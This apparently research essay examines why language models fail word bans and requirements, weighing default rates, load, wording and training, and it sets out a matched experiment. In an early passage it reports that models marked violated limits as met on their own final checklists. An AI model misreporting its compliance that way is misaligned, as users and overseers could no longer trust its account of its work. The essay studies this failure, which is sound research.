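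Models restated the brief with an average accuracy of 97.3%, but some of their final proposals departed from at least one firm limit despite a correct restatement. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged the proposals, the share that did so ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the share ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the departures Opus found were mild, but human raters also found clear violations in 30 of 109 proposals.

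Restating an instruction clearly doesn't guarantee following it. However, the brief was still in the conversation, so a model could restate it by copying. The models also seemed to miss most of their departures. When a final checklist mentioned a limit that the judge said the model had departed from, the model nearly always marked it as met and never flagged it as a problem. Hao and colleagues, by contrast, saw models report their omissions.

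Prohibitions had the lowest failure rate of any type of limit in these proposals, at 2.5%, and limits on resources had the highest, at 19.8%. A maximum budget is also a kind of ban, since it rules out spending more, so this difference is not clear evidence of an asymmetry between bans and requirements. Limits on resources probably failed more often because the user kept asking for additions, which tend to cost money.

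Vasileva's "comprehension-maintenance gap", the average partial score minus the pass rate, does not directly measure this kind of failure. An answer of 48 words when the prompt asked for exactly 50 fails but gets a partial score of about 0.96, which Vasileva takes as evidence that the model understood. But a model that ignored the instruction and happened to write 48 words would get the same score.

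The gap is 50 points for the rule against using any word twice, 10 points for a single banned word and 2 points for required words. The gap can't be larger than the failure rate, which was about 10% for the banned word and 20% for the required words. Answers that used the banned word therefore received nearly full partial credit, while answers that failed the requirement received very little.

If the gap measured how often models understand an instruction but don't follow it, they would have this problem more with bans than with requirements, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The difference more likely comes from the scoring. One banned word in a long answer probably lowers partial credit only slightly, while an answer that includes none of the required words gets no credit.

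### Does the instruction fade?

The third claim is that the instruction loses influence as the model writes. This effect alone should hurt bans more than requirements, because a model can include a required word in its first sentence, before the instruction fades, but has to avoid a banned word until the end. A faded ban does little harm only when the word is rare, so fading must be combined with default rates to explain why models would omit required words more often than they use banned ones.

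Mittal offers some evidence that making an instruction more prominent helps. In the experiment that added unrelated tasks to a prompt, compliance fell as low as 67%. Compliance was 90% to 100% in a second version, which put the instruction under a heading in capital letters and ended with a reminder to follow it. With five arithmetic problems added, DeepSeek-V3.1 complied 72.2% of the time in the first version and 100% in the second.

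But the second version also dropped the writing task, such as an essay or a rap, and kept only the instruction. With one arithmetic problem, this cut the average answer from 624 tokens to 317. The models had less to do, so the reminder can't explain all of the improvement. When Mittal varied only the reminder in prompts with up to five instructions, including it raised the share of fully compliant answers by an average of just 1.7 to 5.8 points, depending on the model. In some combinations it lowered compliance.

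Reminders had mixed results in Kruthof's experiment too. Pausing twice to review the brief cut the rate of departures from it from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3 235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. Forgetting may therefore explain some of Qwen's failures but hardly any of Llama's.

Repeating a word's definition can also make a model use the word more without making it better at following instructions. In the translation experiment, models used the supplied meaning in 75.5% of cases when the prompt gave the definition twice in a row, and in 86.6% when one copy came at the start of the prompt and the other at the end. When the prompt told models to ignore the new meaning, the same change still raised its use from 61.9% to 77.8%. A reminder that names a required word could likewise work by making the word more likely, so a reminder that names a banned word could backfire.

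### Rival explanations and their predictions

Several simpler explanations could produce the same pattern:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Default rates | Bans do better for rare words and requirements do better for words that most answers would contain. |
| Load | The gap is small with one instruction and grows as the prompt adds instructions or tasks. |
| Wording | The gap changes when the ban and the requirement use the same kind of phrasing. |
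| Conflict with natural text | Models omit words that suit the task badly and break bans on words that are hard to replace. |
| Training | The gap varies between models with the instructions they practised on. |
| Gap between concept and word | Models omit a required word more often than they use the same word when it is banned, even with matched default rates, wording and load. |

Experiments directly support the explanations based on default rates, wording and conflict with natural text, though not all of those experiments compare bans with requirements. The evidence on load is harder to interpret because refusals affect it. These explanations can also work together. For example, a rare word often suits the task badly, and it gets harder to place as other instructions take up room in the answer.

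Training could increase or reduce the asymmetry. Many early models learned to follow instructions from FLAN, a large set of tasks written as instruction templates. *Superfluous Instruction* (Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) reports that those templates contain only positive instructions. Models trained this way have had more practice at doing what a prompt asks for than at avoiding something, so one would expect them to be worse at bans. The paper notes that earlier studies found that language models struggle with negation, but that it was unclear whether the lack of negative examples was the cause.

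Their own experiment shows how badly such models can handle an unfamiliar negative phrase. They took three models trained on FLAN and added a phrase that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "without generating unrelated text", to each question. When the phrase mentioned "questions" instead of "text", the largest model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 53.1% to about 18%. Guessing among the four options would average 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving one of the listed options. When the phrase mentioned "answers", the score fell by only 1.2 points.

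The word inside the phrase therefore mattered far more than it should have. The models are old and the experiment didn't test word bans, but it shows that a model can react to a word in a negative phrase without using the phrase's meaning.

Newer models often learn from checkers that reward them for following instructions, as in the IFBench experiments. A ban on a rare word may teach a model little. If all the sampled answers already avoid the word, they get the same reward, and the training has no better answer to reinforce. A requirement to use the same word would produce both successes and failures, so the model could learn more from it. This kind of training should therefore narrow the gap on rare words over time. Training on bans of likely words should also help models follow bans. Testing this would take separate scores for required and banned words before and after training, which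 the IFBench experiments don't give.

### The best case for the hypothesis

In a stronger version of the hypothesis, the model can copy the word and interpret the instruction correctly, but has trouble finding a place for the word. A ban applies whenever the word is a candidate to come next, but nothing in the text signals when to include a required word. The model has to create a context where the word fits, and may finish the answer without doing so.

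Some of the earlier results fit this version. GPT-2 included many more required concepts when a better search procedure chose its words, with the same network. Adding a steering vector also made models include required words more often. When product keywords suited the task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left them out when they were required far more often than it used them when they were banned. Experiments on rhyme suggest that many models don't plan far ahead.

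However, the strongest recent models can fit hundreds of awkward words into one report. If finding places for words is a general weakness, these models have largely overcome it, at least when the prompt makes those words the main task. Such a weakness would also have little to do with concepts, because difficulty with planning text could affect any string of letters that a prompt requires.

### A matched experiment

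To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need to ban and require the same words in the same tasks, using words that appear in about half of the answers by default. A model that ignored its instructions would then score about 50% on both the bans and the requirements.

The first step is to measure the default rates. For one-word answers, researchers could use Rana's method of adding up the probabilities of a word's different spellings. For longer texts, they can generate answers without the instruction and count how many contain the word, much as *Don't Say It!* did for its Taboo cards. With 100 answers, an estimate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Some words will come out near 50% by chance, so researchers should confirm the rate with a second batch. The rate also has to hold within each task. If a word appeared in every answer to half of the tasks and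 in none of the others, it would average 50%, but each instruction would be trivial in some tasks and very hard in the rest.

Each task would then have a version with no instruction, one that requires the word and one that bans it. Both instructions would be worded positively and negatively. The checker would use the same matching rule for required and banned words, and the researchers would report refusals and cut-off answers separately. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 95% compliance would require about 430 answers per instruction, and more if answers to the same prompt tend to fail together.

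*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses a similar principle to test small models, changing the instruction while keeping the input the same. If a model still gives its usual answer when the instruction requires a different one, it has fallen back on its default behavior. In the word experiment, the answers without an instruction would show what that default is.

After each answer, researchers would use a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the instruction and say whether its answer complied. Correct restatements would make misunderstanding a less likely cause of failure, although the model could still copy the instruction from the prompt without understanding it. Two further versions of the test would help separate the three claims. In one, the prompt would define the required or banned word instead of printing it. In the other, the model would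 answer in two parts, with a reminder in between.

| Result | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|
| Models fail both instructions equally often | Default rates caused much of the gap in earlier tests |
| The gap appears with only one kind of wording | The phrasing of the instruction |
| Models omit more only when the prompt defines the word | Failure to retrieve the word |
| Models omit more, but the reminder removes the difference | Failure to keep the instruction active |
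| Models omit more despite the reminder and restate the instruction correctly | Failure to act on an understood instruction |

Even the last result wouldn't show that concepts have anything to do with the problem. A further test could require invented words such as "blorf" alongside real words that are just as rare in the task. If models omitted both equally often, their trouble would be with fitting in an unlikely string of letters, whether or not it stood for a concept.
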